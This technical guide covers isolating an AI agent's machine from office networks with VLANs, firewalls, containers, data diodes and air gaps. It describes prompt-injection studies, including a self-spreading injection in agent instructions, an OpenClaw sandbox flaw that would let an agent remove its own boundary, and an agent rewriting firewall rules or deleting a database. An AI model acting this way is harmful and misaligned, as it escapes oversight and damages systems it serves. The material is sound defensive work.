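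An attacker who can only send login requests from the agent's machine needs a flaw in the login server or an administrator's password to take control of the server. The password may be easier to get. If an administrator signs in to the agent's machine with an account that works across the company, whoever controls the machine may be able to capture the login and use it elsewhere. *Practical Graph Optimisation and AI-Driven Models for Active Directory Security Hardening* (2026) traces the study of such attacks in Active Directory, Microsoft's login system, to Dunagan, Zheng and Simon. In 2009 they described an "identity snowball attack", in which access to one account leads to further accounts and eventually to the most valuable systems.

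A device-management server can be just as dangerous. On 11 March 2026, a cyberattack disrupted the medical technology company Stryker worldwide. According to public reports summarised by the law firm Alston & Bird, the attackers used Microsoft Intune, a service for managing company devices, to wipe thousands of them remotely. TechTarget's *CISA urges companies to bolster Microsoft Intune systems after Stryker cyberattack* reports that the security group Cisco Talos thinks the attackers probably got into the management console. They then reportedly used its built-in wipe function. No AI agent was involved, but the case shows why the graph needs arrows for instructions as well as connections. A firewall between the devices would not have stopped a wipe command from a service whose commands they were set up to accept. A week after the attack, CISA (2026) urged companies to require a second administrator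 to approve such actions.

In the example, the company can remove the flow to the login server and create local accounts on the agent's machine for the two people who maintain it. The firewall then permits two flows. Even if the agent takes over both remaining servers, it gets only the eight services on those two machines and the proxy's internet access.

| Arrangement | Direct reach in the office | Worst-case indirect reach in the office |
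|---|---|---|
| Flat network | 1,200 services on 300 machines | The same 1,200 |
| Segment with proxy, log server and login server | 3 services on 3 machines | 1,200 services on 300 machines |
| Segment with proxy and log server | 2 services on 2 machines | 8 services on 2 machines |

Removing the log server's flow instead would have left the worst case at 1,200, so the choice of flow matters more than the number of flows. *Measuring Ransomware Lateral Movement Susceptibility via Privilege-Weighted Adjacency Matrix Exponentiation* (Tyagi and Murugesan, 2025) reaches a similar conclusion using probabilities instead of yes-or-no answers. Tyagi and Murugesan score each type of service by how useful it is to an attacker moving onwards. They use the scores to calculate the chance that an attacker gets from one machine to another within a set number of steps, and the share of machines an average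 attack would compromise. On data from real company networks, removing the highest-scoring connections reduced both figures the most. Tyagi and Murugesan work for ColorTokens, which sells segmentation products, and their results depend on how well the scores match real attacks, but the method is still useful for deciding which connections to remove first.

Someone has to delete accounts on the agent's machine by hand when an administrator leaves, and those accounts need passwords that aren't used elsewhere. *The epidemiology of lateral movement* (2019) maps a Windows network of 3,791 systems by drawing an arrow wherever a local administrator account on one system gives administrator access to another. An account that gives direct access to only a few machines can still lead to many through a chain of these connections.

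Some companies cannot easily give up a shared server. For payment card systems, the PCI Security Standards Council describes putting shared servers in their own zone between the office and the protected systems. The firewall blocks all direct traffic between the office and the protected systems, and office users' accounts on the shared servers give no access beyond them. This makes a takeover harder, but the connection remains and still belongs on the graph. For a single agent with two administrators, removing the connection is simpler and safer.

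### Connections people forget

The search works only if the graph includes every connection. The ones below are easy to miss because other software sets them up or they do not use the office cable.

| Connection | How it can become a path | How it shows up in an inventory |
|---|---|---|
| Name lookup (DNS), which turns a name such as example.com into an address | The company's lookup server passes questions on to outside servers, and a question can carry data | Traffic on port 53; a lookup server in the machine's network settings |
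| Shared login | One server controls accounts on many machines | Traffic on ports 88, 389 or 636; the machine's name in the company directory |
| Backup | The backup server may be able to read or replace files on every machine it protects | A backup program on the machine; an entry in the backup server's list of clients |
| Remote administration | A support tool can run commands on many machines | Open ports 22 or 3389; a support program that keeps a connection open to its maker |
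| File sync | A file the agent changes appears on colleagues' computers | A sync program among the running programs; repeated traffic to a storage provider |
| Wireless | The machine joins a second network through the air | An active Wi-Fi adapter; saved network names; an entry in the access point's client list |
| VPN client | An encrypted link carries traffic into another network past the local rules | An extra virtual network adapter and extra routes in the machine's settings |
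| Host with two network cards | The machine connects to both sides of the boundary | Two addresses in different ranges; the same machine in two segments' lists |
| IPv6, the newer system of internet addresses | Rules written for the older system, IPv4, may not cover it | Addresses containing colons; services that answer only an IPv6 scan |

Products sold as isolated can still allow DNS lookups. BeyondTrust (2026) found that an Amazon sandbox for AI-written code, advertised as offering "complete isolation with no external access", allowed public lookups that an attacker could use to communicate with it. Amazon has since closed this gap. If the outbound proxy looks up names itself, the agent's machine may not need a DNS server. The proxy should also refuse requests to private addresses, because the agent can reach whatever the proxy can reach without taking it over. OpenClaw publishes a list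 of address ranges to block, including IPv6 ranges.

Outside contractors often have remote access that nobody counts as part of the network. The NSA describes a 2013 breach in which criminals obtained the login details of a heating and air-conditioning company that monitored temperatures in an American retailer's stores. They used the contractor's access to enter the retailer's network, installed malware on the payment tills and stole data on about 40 million cards. A contractor who maintains the agent's machine also needs an entry on the flow list.

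A host on two networks is particularly hard to notice because each network looks separate when examined alone. TechTarget's *Volexity details Russia's novel 'Nearest Neighbor Attack'* (2024) reports the security company Volexity's account of a Russian state group that targeted an organisation in Washington, D.C., from thousands of miles away. The attackers broke into organisations in nearby buildings, found a computer with wired and wireless connections, and used its Wi-Fi to join the target's network. After the target thought it had fixed the problem, they returned through its guest Wi-Fi. The target believed the guest network was completely isolated from its wired network, but one system was accessible from both. A search that included that system would have shown a path from the guest network to the target's most valuable data.

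OpenClaw can add connections of its own. OpenClaw's *Network exposure* recommends using Tailscale, a VPN service, to reach the agent gateway from another device, rather than opening the gateway to the local network. This keeps the gateway off the office network but joins the agent's machine to a private network whose access rules the company's firewall does not control. On Macs, the gateway also announces its presence to nearby devices unless someone turns this off. The fullest announcement includes a file path that reveals the user's name.

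The administrator should check the agent gateway's port separately. The University of Chinese Academy of Sciences checklist *关于OpenClaw等开源AI智能体网络安全风险排查* (in Chinese) gives Linux, macOS and Windows commands that list what is listening on that port, 18789. If the result shows 0.0.0.0:18789, or :::18789 for IPv6, the gateway accepts connections through every network adapter on the machine. The administrator should then scan the machine from outside, over both IPv4 and IPv6. OpenClaw warns that ports opened for a container can bypass the machine's usual firewall rules, and that IPv6 needs a separate set of rules.

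### Where the boundary goes

The boundary should enclose the agent's machine and anything that serves only the agent, such as its own storage or a local model. Servers that core systems also depend on belong outside it. The organisation can remove each connection that crosses the boundary, replace it with something that only the agent uses, or add it to the flow list with a purpose and the name of the person responsible. If a machine has a network card on each side, the organisation must remove one of them, unless the machine's job is to enforce the boundary.

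The administrator then repeats the search using the planned connections instead of the current ones. If the search still reaches a core system, the plan needs another change before anyone writes firewall rules or buys a switch. The search checks only network paths, not online accounts whose passwords the agent holds.

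## Separating by configuration: virtual networks, firewalls, virtual machines and containers

Under the plan, the agent's machine may connect only to the outbound proxy and the log server. The cheapest way to block all other connections is usually to configure equipment and software the company already has.

A single forbidden connection illustrates how each method works. Suppose a planted instruction makes the agent, whose machine has the address 10.0.50.10, try to connect to the customer database at 10.0.20.15 on port 5432.

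### Virtual networks

Suppose the office sockets on the switch are on VLAN 20 and the agent's socket is on VLAN 50. A cable between two switches has to carry both groups' traffic, so the first switch tags each packet with its VLAN number and the second switch reads the tag.

Before a computer sends anything to a neighbour, it broadcasts a request to the whole network to find which device holds the neighbour's address. If the agent's machine broadcasts a request for the database's address, 10.0.20.15, the switch passes it only to the sockets numbered 50. The database never receives the request, so the agent's machine gets no reply and the attempt fails. The switch normally keeps no record of it.

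The machine can also send the packet to a router. Many office switches route as well, and they forward packets between VLANs 20 and 50 unless someone has configured them not to. VLANs therefore must be combined with one of the next two methods.

The agent and office networks share the switch, its software and the cables between switches. One wrong VLAN number is enough to put the agent back on the office network, for example if someone moves desks and assigns the agent's port to the office VLAN (20). Configuring that port as a link between switches is worse, because such a link can carry every VLAN.

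### Separate routing tables

A router looks up a packet's destination in a routing table to find where to send it. Some routers support virtual routing and forwarding (VRF), which lets them keep several tables and use a different one for each group of connections. If the agent's connection has its own table, the router looks up the agent's packets only in that table. If the table has no entry covering the office network, the router discards any packet the agent sends there and usually reports that the destination is unreachable.

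This is imprecise because a route opens a whole range of addresses, so it cannot allow access to the log service without also allowing access to the file share on the same server. The two sides still share the router's processor, memory and software, and one copied route is enough to join them. The default route, which the router uses when no other entry matches, can also join them in a less obvious way. If both tables send such traffic to the same internet firewall, and that firewall has a route to the office, the agent's packet can travel out to the firewall and back in to the office.

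### Firewalls that refuse by default

A firewall can distinguish individual services. It compares each new connection with its rules from top to bottom and applies the first one that fits. On a firewall that handles only the agent's boundary, the two allowed flows need three rules:

| Order | From | To | Port | Action |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | Agent's machine | Outbound proxy | 3128 | Allow |
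| 2 | Agent's machine | Log server | 6514 | Allow |
| 3 | Anywhere | Anywhere | Any | Refuse and record |

The packet for the database matches neither of the first two rules, so the third rule blocks it. The firewall can either send back a refusal or discard the packet silently, which leaves the agent's program waiting until it times out. In both cases the administrator gets a record of the attempt. Replies need no separate rule, because the firewall tracks the connections it has allowed. If the log server tries to open a connection to the agent, though, the third rule blocks it.

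The third rule is what makes this a default refusal. Without it, the administrator would have to think of every connection worth blocking.

The firewall connects to both sides, so their separation depends on its software and its rule list. Because the firewall applies the first rule that matches, one broad rule near the top overrides the rules below it. An administrator might add a temporary "allow anything to anywhere" rule while troubleshooting and forget to remove it.

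### Rules on each machine

A firewall between segments does not inspect traffic inside a segment. If three teams each have an agent in the same test segment, one compromised agent can attack the other two. Microsegmentation deals with this by enforcing rules at each machine, usually through the firewall built into its operating system. A central server distributes the rules.

Either the agent's own machine or the database server can then block the forbidden packet. Blocking it at the database server is much more dependable, because an attacker with administrator rights on the agent's machine can switch off that machine's rules but not the database server's. The machines still share the whole underlying network, and the central server is a single point of failure for their separation because it can send every machine a rule that allows all traffic.

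### Kubernetes policies that nothing enforces

Kubernetes, a widely used system for running containers across a group of machines, has its own form of per-machine rules. Its smallest unit is a pod, one or more containers that share a network address. Each machine is called a node. An administrator describes the permitted connections in a text called a NetworkPolicy and submits it to a central control server.

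The control server stores the policy, but a separate component, the network plugin, has to read it and set up the packet filtering. Some plugins cannot do this, and the Kubernetes documentation explains that the policy then has no effect. Because Kubernetes allows all traffic to and from a pod by default, the agent's packet can still leave the pod. The control server accepts the policy and displays it on request even when it isn't enforced, so only a real connection attempt reveals the problem.

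A plugin that does enforce policies still leaves gaps. Policies can only add permissions, so if one policy limits the agent to the proxy and another permits port 443 at any address, as Red Hat's sample for OpenClaw does, the agent can reach any address on that port as well as the proxy. A pod can always exchange traffic with the node it runs on. Policies often don't apply to pods that use the node's own network address, because most plugins cannot distinguish their traffic from the node's. A pod that starts just after someone submits a new policy may run unprotected for a while, and a connection that was already open may stay open after the policy takes effect.

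The notation is also easy to get wrong. A rule can admit pods that have a certain label and belong to a certain group. One extra hyphen changes "and" to "or", and the rule then admits every pod in the group. As of version 1.36, NetworkPolicy cannot log blocked connections, so an administrator needs another tool to see the agent's failed attempts.

### Virtual machines

The hypervisor, the software that runs virtual machines, gives each one a share of the real computer's memory and a simulated network card. The processor blocks each virtual machine from using memory outside its share. Everything on the computer still depends on the same hardware, hypervisor and host system.

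A virtual machine does not restrict network traffic by itself. If the administrator bridges its virtual network card to the office network, it joins that network like any other office computer, and the packet reaches the database. In the other common arrangement, the virtual machine shares the host's address and can contact whatever the host can. The company's firewall then cannot distinguish the agent's traffic from the host's, so it cannot apply separate rules to the agent. The agent's virtual machine needs its own address in its own VLAN, with the firewall rules described above.

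A single failure can undo this separation. Someone can connect the virtual machine's virtual network card to the wrong network, or a flaw in the hypervisor or the host's kernel can let a program inside the virtual machine read or control the host.

### Containers

The host's kernel gives each container its own list of network interfaces and its own routing table. If the operator gives the container no network, it has only the internal address 127.0.0.1, so the packet for the database has no route and fails immediately with an error inside the container. If the operator connects the container to a virtual switch on the host, which is the usual arrangement, the packet travels out through the host and only rules outside the container can stop it. Under a third setting, the container uses the host's network directly and has no network boundary.

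A container shares the host's kernel, which also enforces the separation between them. A single kernel flaw, or a setting that gives the container access to the host's network, can break that separation.

Some products combine the two methods by running each agent in a very small virtual machine. The University of Cambridge's *Docker Sandboxes for agentic AI* describes the university's experimental use of one such product for coding agents. Each sandbox has its own kernel, so the agent cannot reach the host's files or programs, and the network blocks any connection the team has not permitted. When a request fails, a log records the address and the reason.

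Docker's sandboxes send web requests through a filtering proxy on the host. The proxy checks the name of the requested site against the policy and stops blocked requests before contacting the site. Docker warns that a program may still get data out through a permitted site, and that every proxy for encrypted web traffic has this weakness.

| Method | What both sides share | What enforces the rule | What happens to the packet for the database | One failure that joins the sides |
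|---|---|---|---|---|
| VLAN | Switch and linking cables | Switch | Never arrives; no record | Wrong number on a socket |
| Separate routing tables | Router | Router | Discarded for lack of a route | One copied route |
| Firewall | Firewall | Rule list | Refused and recorded | A broad rule above the refusal |
| Rules on each machine | Network and central rule server | Each machine's operating system | Refused at the sender or receiver | A bad rule from the central server |
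| Virtual machine | Computer, hypervisor and host kernel | Hypervisor for memory; outside rules for traffic | Passes unless outside rules stop it | A bridged network card or a hypervisor flaw |
| Container with no network | Computer and kernel | Kernel | Immediate error; no route | The host-network setting or a kernel flaw |

### The flaw in OpenClaw's sandbox

OpenClaw can run the agent's tools in a Docker container. Suwansathit and colleagues found that in early versions, the container's network boundary depended entirely on settings in OpenClaw's configuration. OpenClaw copied these settings, without checking them, into the command that starts the container.

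One setting could put the container on the host's network, which would have given the tools the same access to the office network as the host, even with the sandbox on. Another could share host files and folders with the container, including the Docker socket, which programs use to control Docker. Any program that can reach this socket can start new containers with full rights over the host. Two more settings could turn off Linux protections that limit what a contained program can request from the kernel.

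The developers had assumed that only the operator would write these settings, but a malicious plugin, a tampered configuration file or an agent session with write access to the configuration could also have changed them. An agent with that access could have removed its own boundary. Suwansathit and colleagues inferred this from the code and its fix, not from an observed attack.

OpenClaw version 2026.2.15 checks the settings and refuses the dangerous ones. *CVE-2026-27002 Detail*, the US National Vulnerability Database entry dated 19 February 2026, lists the flaw's severity as 7.7 out of 10. The fix added 691 lines of code and removed 6, which Suwansathit and colleagues take as evidence that the isolation had come from Docker's defaults and that OpenClaw had enforced nothing itself.

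According to GitLab's *GHSA-ww6v-v748-x7g9* (2026), the repair in version 2026.2.23 stopped the container from joining the host's network but still let it join the network of another container on the same machine. If that other container ran an internal dashboard, for example, the agent's tools could have used services meant only for the dashboard. Version 2026.2.24 fixed this flaw, which GitLab rates as medium severity.

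Researchers filed 470 security advisories against OpenClaw between 31 January and 15 April 2026. Suwansathit and colleagues count 39 of them at the container boundary, including 2 rated critical and 14 rated high severity.

Current versions of OpenClaw are stricter. They check shared folders twice, the second time after following any links to their real location, and operators cannot switch off the list of forbidden folders. If someone tells the agent to run a tool in the sandbox and no sandbox is available, the tool fails instead of running on the host.

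An operator can still enable the sandbox for only some sessions. OpenClaw's *Sandbox vs tool policy vs elevated* lists three modes: "off", "all" and "non-main", which confines every session except the main one. The main session is normally the owner's conversation with the agent. If the owner asks for a summary of a web page in that unconfined session, an instruction hidden in the page can make the agent run commands on the host. The same document describes a command that shows whether a given session is confined.

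### Sandboxes under attack

Two studies tested agent sandboxes directly. In *AgentWorm*, Zhang, Wei and colleagues (2026) built a prompt injection that spreads from agent to agent. An attack counted as successful only if it wrote itself into the agent's standing instructions, ran when the agent restarted and passed itself on. They tested nine combinations of three delivery methods and three harmful payloads on OpenClaw, running each combination five times on each of four models: Minimax-M2.5, DeepSeek-V3.2, GLM-5 and Kimi-K2.5.

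The sandbox reduced the attack success rate from 65 per cent to zero. The models were just as likely to believe the planted text, but the attack's changes to the instruction file went into a temporary container and disappeared with it.

That result is strong evidence about files, but it is almost no evidence about network separation. Zhang and colleagues did not test which machines the agent could contact, and they excluded attacks that break out of the container. The result probably would not hold if an operator gave the container write access to the agent's real instruction files.

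*Toward Securing AI Agents Like Operating Systems* (Pirch, Horlboge and colleagues, 2026) compared four self-hosted agents. The researchers ran each one in a fresh virtual machine, tried 16 attacks up to three times each, and monitored the operating system to check what each attack actually did. All 16 attacks succeeded against OpenClaw, which ran with its sandbox off, the default setting. Five of the attacks targeted what a sandbox should protect, such as saved passwords and the agent's own program files. Nanobot, a small agent whose sandbox the researchers had turned on, blocked all five. IronClaw and NemoClaw each blocked four. IronClaw let an attacker change its configuration, and NemoClaw revealed its standing instructions. The researchers attributed both failures to minor mistakes.

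Of the four, only NemoClaw stopped the agent from fetching any web address an attacker chose, but all four would send messages to strangers over their permitted chat service.

### Wrong settings

Configuration mistakes that allow too much traffic can last for years, because everything still works and usually nobody complains. Examples include a wrong VLAN number, a forgotten firewall rule and a Kubernetes network policy with no plugin to enforce it. Mistakes that block too much traffic draw complaints within the hour.

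Measured rates for such mistakes are scarce, but Zhang and colleagues offer one for OpenClaw. In April 2026 they collected configuration files that people had published on GitHub and could read 82 of them. None had the sandbox on, and three restricted which commands the agent could run. Fifty-one required a login at the agent gateway, so many of these operators had thought about security but had controlled access to the agent instead of limiting what it could do.

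The figure of zero is uncertain. People who publish their configuration may not be typical, and only 14 of the files came from installations in active use. The count may also be wrong, because Zhang and colleagues looked for a setting called "tools.sandbox", whereas OpenClaw's documentation puts the main switch under "agents.defaults.sandbox". If they missed that switch, some of the 82 may have had a sandbox. Still, a feature that is off by default will be off in many places, and an auditor should assume it is off until the operator shows otherwise.

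### Flaws in the enforcing software

Correct settings do not help if an attacker can take over the program that applies them. A firewall is an obvious target because it is a computer connected to every segment it separates.

In October 2026, Palo Alto Networks confirmed that PHP2Shell, a pair of flaws in the programming language PHP, affected every version of the software on its firewalls. The flaws let an attacker run code on a web server without logging in. As of 22 October, the company had not yet released a fixed version, according to Help Net Security's *What the PHP2Shell vulnerability means for Fortinet, Cisco and Palo Alto customers* (2026). The risk was highest for firewalls whose management page accepted connections from the internet. Fortinet had said its FortiGate firewalls were not affected, and Cisco was still checking 31 products and services.

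A week later, the security company Dream described a campaign by a group with links to China, according to Help Net Security's *Chinese hackers used VMware ESX zero-day* (2026). The attackers combined PHP2Shell with a Linux kernel flaw, took full control of 25 firewalls, and extracted passwords from Active Directory login servers. Dream did not name the maker of the firewalls, but Palo Alto Networks reported at the same time that attackers were using PHP2Shell against its management pages.

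On 9 September 2026, CISA added two more firewall flaws, from other makers, to its catalogue of flaws that attackers are using, according to Security NEXT's *「FortiOS」や「NetScaler」など脆弱性4件の悪用を警告* (2026, in Japanese). CVE-2026-20079 gives an outsider full control of the Cisco software that manages a company's firewalls. CVE-2025-25249 lets an attacker run code on Fortinet firewalls by sending them specially made packets. Cisco had announced its flaw in March and Fortinet in January, so a company that was slow to update stayed exposed for months after the announcement.

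Attackers can also cross a boundary through devices that work in pairs on either side of it. Cisco's Expressway, which connects calls and meetings, has one half in an outer segment and the other on the internal network. Infosecurity Magazine's *Critical Cisco Expressway Flaw Exploited in Attacks* relays the Moscow security company F6's account of an attack that CISA acted on in November 2026. The intruders took over two outer devices, used one to reach two internal ones, and prepared to search the internal network for passwords.

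An attack on the firewall between an agent and the office would start from the agent's segment, not the internet, so the administrator has to block access to the firewall's management page from that segment too.

Researchers also disclosed flaws in hypervisors and the kernels beneath them in autumn 2026. In October, the security researcher Paulos Yibelo disclosed PwnEscape (CVE-2026-99999), which he had found during a contest run by the cloud company Vercel. Early coverage, including Cybernews' *Massive zero-day*, put the flaw in KVM, the part of Linux that runs virtual machines. iTnews' *Researchers turn PwnEscape Linux flaw into Firecracker breakout* instead places it in the host kernel's ordinary network code, which handles packets leaving a virtual machine. The flaw can't be fixed from inside the virtual machine, so the operator has to update the host's kernel and restart the host.

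PwnEscape let a virtual machine read the host's memory on Vercel's live service, but Yibelo took over the host only in a laboratory, according to The Hacker News' *Critical PwnEscape Linux Kernel Vulnerability Lets Guest VMs Read Host Memory* (2026). For the laboratory demonstration, Yibelo also left out a protective layer that production systems are supposed to use. Amazon said its main cloud services were not affected.

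In November, researchers used another flaw, CVE-2026-99312, to read 127 gigabytes of a host's memory from a single virtual machine at the cloud provider DigitalOcean (The Hacker News, *Linux KVM Flaw CVE-2026-99312 Lets Guest VMs Access Host Memory*, 2026). The flaw affects AMD-based hosts that allow virtual machines to run inside other virtual machines. A host's memory can contain the passwords and data of everything that runs on it. If the agent and the customer database have virtual machines on the same host, the agent could obtain customer records from that memory without sending any traffic to the database, so the firewall could not block it.

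These attacks begin with a program running inside the virtual machine. With most software, an attacker has to do much of the work just to get that far. An agent runs commands as its normal job, so one successful prompt injection may be enough to run such a program. AI also seems to be making these flaws easier to find. Yibelo's team used an OpenAI model, and Cybernews reports that a series of AI-discovered kernel flaws had already reduced confidence in containers. A company can limit the damage by keeping core systems off any computer that hosts an agent.

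### Misused administrator accounts

Anyone who can log in to the switch, firewall or hypervisor can connect the agents to the business network through its ordinary settings. They don't need to exploit a flaw, and the change looks like routine work.

Warp Panda, a Chinese espionage group, usually breaks in through an internet-facing device and then moves to vCenter, the console from which a company manages all its VMware virtual machines. According to the security company CrowdStrike, the group also used a flaw in VMware's hypervisor, CVE-2026-41709, in early 2026 that left gaps in the activity records. Broadcom, the maker, fixed it in July. The flaw made it harder to find out afterwards who had opened a boundary, although it did not open one itself. Records of changes should therefore go to a separate log server, where the hypervisor's administrators cannot edit them.

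A stolen login can also give an attacker more control than the account should allow. Help Net Security's *CISA flags exploited flaws in Palo Alto, Cisco and Ahsay products* (2026) describes CVE-2026-0322, which lets someone who has logged in to a Palo Alto Networks firewall run any program on it with full rights. Palo Alto Networks had seen very limited use of the flaw by mid-October. It advises customers to update and to accept management connections only from trusted internal addresses.

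The protection that several layers give also depends on their administrator accounts. A company might put the agent in a virtual machine, in its own VLAN, behind a firewall. An attacker who breaks out of the virtual machine would still have to get past the firewall, provided the host has no connection to the office network. But if the same password opens the hypervisor, the switch and the firewall, an attacker who steals it can get past all three. Using different accounts for each layer, with a second person to approve changes, keeps the layers independent.

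The agent should have no login to any of the systems that enforce its separation. If an agent asked to "fix the connection to the database" can find credentials for the firewall, it may change the firewall's rules to do so. For the same reason, the agent should not be able to change its own settings. NemoClaw, for instance, builds OpenClaw's configuration into the container in a form the agent cannot alter.

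### What logical separation does well

Configuration allows much finer control than physical separation. A firewall can let the agent send records to the log server on port 6514 and block its access to every other service on that machine. An outbound proxy can allow one website and block another on the same server.

Changes are also quick. An administrator can open a flow from a desk for a two-week trial and then close it, or cut the agent off within a minute when something looks wrong. Mistakes spread faster too, so it is useful to record who made each change and when it should end.

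Separating by configuration costs little because most offices already own a switch that supports VLANs and a firewall that can separate them. Setting up a first test segment may take an afternoon and require no purchases. After that, people need to spend time on updates and on reviewing the rules.

Finally, all permitted traffic passes through a point where someone can monitor it. If an agent that summarises sales reports from copies tries to connect to the customer database, the firewall refuses the connection and records the time, source and destination. The agent has no reason to contact that database, so the log entry may be the first sign that somebody else is directing it.

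## Separating by hardware: dedicated machines, separate cabling and one-way links

A forgotten firewall rule or a stolen administrator password can undo separation by configuration, because the agent and the office network still share equipment. An organisation can remove that shared equipment in stages, each of which closes some of the paths between the two. The later stages also cut off services the agent normally relies on.

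### From a separate computer to no connection

The smallest step is to give the agent its own computer but leave it on the office network. No core system shares that computer, so a flaw that lets a virtual machine read its host's memory does not expose customer records. The agent can still send traffic to the customer database over the network.

The organisation can also give the agent's network its own switch and cables and join it to the office network only through a firewall. A wrong VLAN number on an office switch then cannot put the agent on the office network, because the agent's cable does not go to that switch. The separation is still logical because both networks share a computer, the firewall, though the separate switches and cables can make it look physical. For such connections, the Australian Signals Directorate (2026) advises administrators to manage the equipment over a path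 isolated from both networks, and to test it after every change and at least every six months.

A one-way link replaces the firewall with hardware that can carry data in only one direction. A cable still connects the two networks, but changing settings cannot make the link two-way. The link therefore counts as physical separation, although data still crosses in the permitted direction.

With no connection at all, often called an air gap, data crosses only when a person carries it.

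| Arrangement | What still joins the two sides | Physical separation? | What happens to the packet for the database | What could open a two-way path |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Dedicated computer on the office network | Switch and cables | No | It arrives | The path is already open |
| Own switch and cables, joined by a firewall | Firewall | No, logical | The firewall refuses and records it | A wrong rule, a firewall flaw or a stolen password |
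| One-way link | One fibre, in one direction | Yes, though data crosses one way | No connection forms, because the database cannot reply | A second link or cable |
| No connection | Nothing | Yes | It never leaves the agent's network | A new cable or wireless link |

### How a one-way link works

An ordinary fibre-optic connection has two strands, one for each direction, with a light transmitter at one end of each strand and a detector at the other. A one-way link keeps a single strand, with only a transmitter at the sending end and only a detector at the receiving end. Scott's *Tactical Data Diodes for Industrial Automation and Control Systems* describes the general principle as physically disconnecting either the transmit or the receive connection. The industry usually calls such a link a "data diode", which the *Data Diode* glossary entry from NIST, the US standards institute, defines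 as a device that allows data to travel in only one direction.

Most network software cannot use such a link directly. Suppose the agent's machine has to send its records to the log server in the office. Like most programs, it would use TCP, a method of reliable delivery that opens a connection in three steps:

1. The agent's machine asks to open a connection.
2. The log server replies that it is ready.
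3. The agent's machine confirms, and the data starts to flow.

Over a one-way link, the request may arrive, but the reply cannot return. The agent's machine repeats its request a few times, then gives up without sending any records. Loke describes this failure for OPC UA and MQTT, two industrial protocols that run on TCP. Secure web traffic also fails, because the two sides must exchange messages before they can encrypt anything.

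A one-way link therefore normally has a stand-in server at each end. The sending server acts as the log server for the agent's machine: it completes the three steps, accepts the records and confirms receipt. It then sends the records over the fibre in a format that needs no replies. The receiving server reassembles them and delivers them to the real log server over a separate connection.

Over a one-way link, the receiving server cannot request missing parts of a record. The sending server can number the parts, so that gaps show up, and send extra copies. A complete failure is harder to notice from the sending side, because if the fibre breaks, the sending server may go on confirming records that never reach the office. To catch this, the sending server can send a test message every minute, and the receiving server can raise an alarm in the office when one does not arrive.

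The direction of the link determines what it protects. A one-way link from the agent's network to the office network suits logs and finished summaries. An attacker who controls the agent can send harmful content through it but gets no reply, so cannot explore the office network or steal its records over that link. A link into the agent's network lets documents and updates in but nothing out, which suits an agent that works with confidential data. *SINA One Way H*, a data sheet from the German manufacturer secunet, lists security updates and internet research results among the things to bring in this way.

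Installing one link in each direction lets the agent send prompts to an outside model and receive the answers, but together the links form a two-way path, and the separation again depends on software. The UK's National Cyber Security Centre and agencies in six other countries advise against a similar design in *Secure connectivity principles for Operational Technology (OT)*, their 2026 guidance on networks that control machinery. They call it an "anti-pattern" to use a diode each way with software on the trusted side to manage the exchange.

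Some products imitate a one-way link in software, which is a form of logical separation. Cogent DataHub's *Using Data Diodes*, a product manual, explains that the software's diode mode discards incoming application data immediately. The computer still processes the control messages that keep the connection open, so an attacker can target the code that handles them. A firewall rule that permits only outgoing connections is also logical separation, and it is not one-way because it lets replies back in.

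### What hardware separation removes

If no device is connected to both networks, a wrong VLAN number, a copied route, a broad firewall rule or a flaw in firewall software cannot open a path between them. The attackers who took over 25 firewalls in October 2026 could not have reached a second network through a firewall that was not connected to it. An agent with no internet connection also cannot misuse a cloud password it finds. Without internet access, the agent that deleted PocketOS's database could not have sent the deletion request.

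A one-way link gives the same protection against a return path. NCSC confirms that a configuration mistake cannot restore two-way traffic. In an emergency, a site can cut its other connections and leave the one-way link running, so people outside still receive the logs. But the stand-in servers have their own settings and software. A mistake there can send the wrong file across, and a flaw in the receiving server could let a harmful message run code on it. According to the guidance, a diode guarantees only the direction of the data, so checking the content is a separate job.

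If someone plugs in a cable between the two switches, the separation ends immediately, and no firewall records the change. But that person has to be in the building, and anyone who inspects the room can find the cable, whereas an attacker with a stolen password can change a firewall rule remotely.

### How attackers have entered disconnected networks

Removable drives are the best-documented way into a disconnected network. ESET (2021), a Slovak security company, compared all 17 sets of malware then publicly known to be designed for such networks. All 17 were for spying, targeted Windows and used USB drives to carry data across the gap. More than three-quarters used malicious shortcut files, or the Windows feature that starts programs from a drive automatically, to infect the first isolated machine or to spread from there.

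The survey is less informative about other routes because ESET counted only malware with a hidden offline channel to the attacker. This excludes a worm that arrives on a laptop and never contacts the attacker. Infections on isolated machines can also go unnoticed for years because those machines don't send suspicious files to security companies.

The most famous of the 17 is Stuxnet, a worm discovered in 2010 that altered the programs of industrial controllers. Its likely target was Iran's uranium enrichment plant at Natanz, whose control systems had no internet connection. Grooten (2014) recounts in *Stuxnet infected Natanz plant via carefully selected targets* that the infection started at five Iranian companies and organisations closely linked to the nuclear programme. The security company Symantec suggested that a contractor might have carried the worm into the plant, perhaps on a removable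 drive, but called this speculation. Symantec also noted that the worm contained everything it needed for sabotage without an internet connection, because its makers could not count on contacting it once it was inside.

Later malware can exchange messages with its makers by using the drive as a courier. A group known as GoldenJackal attacked a South Asian country's embassy in Belarus from 2019, and used newer tools against a government body in an EU country from May 2022 to March 2024. ESET reconstructed the embassy attack as follows:

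1. An infected PC with internet access copies the malware to any USB drive that someone plugs in. The malware probably hides a folder on the drive and takes its name and icon.
2. Someone plugs the drive into an isolated PC and opens what looks like the folder. The malware starts, and saves a description of the PC to the drive.
3. When the drive returns to the connected PC, the malware there sends the description to the attackers' server, which sends back programs for the isolated PC.
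4. On the drive's next visit, the isolated PC runs those programs without anyone clicking on them.

ESET did not recover every component and inferred the folder trick from a related tool. It also could not establish how the attackers first got into the connected PCs.

Attackers still use this method. *APT37 Adds New Capabilities for Air-Gapped Networks* (Park, 2026) describes tools that the security company Zscaler found in December 2025 and attributes to a group backed by North Korea. One tool relays commands and stolen files on removable drives. Another hides the user's files on a drive and replaces them with malicious shortcuts of the same names, so the user infects the next computer by opening what looks like their own document. People are also not very careful with drives. Researchers at the University of Illinois left 297 of them around their campus, and people plugged in 48 per cent,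 according to Hindustan Times' *Insider threats, network air gaps, secret rooms*.

An agent makes a simpler attack possible. A document on a clean drive can contain a planted instruction in plain English, and virus scanners look for malicious code rather than instructions of this kind. If an employee carries the document across the gap, the instruction can reach the agent without exploiting any software flaw. The agent might then add confidential figures to its summary, which the employee carries back out.

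A maintenance laptop is more dangerous than a drive because it is a complete computer that may have been on several other networks that week. NCSC gives the example of malware spreading from an infected laptop through a production network. On a small agent network, the laptop probably belongs to the administrator who brings the updates.

Some networks have forgotten connections. The guidance warns that an unsecured radio link may be missing from the network diagram and that supplied equipment may contain undocumented devices. Likely examples around an agent are a small computer's built-in Wi-Fi adapter, a printer that offers its own wireless network, and a mobile modem left over from an old support contract. A phone charging from the agent's machine may also share its internet connection.

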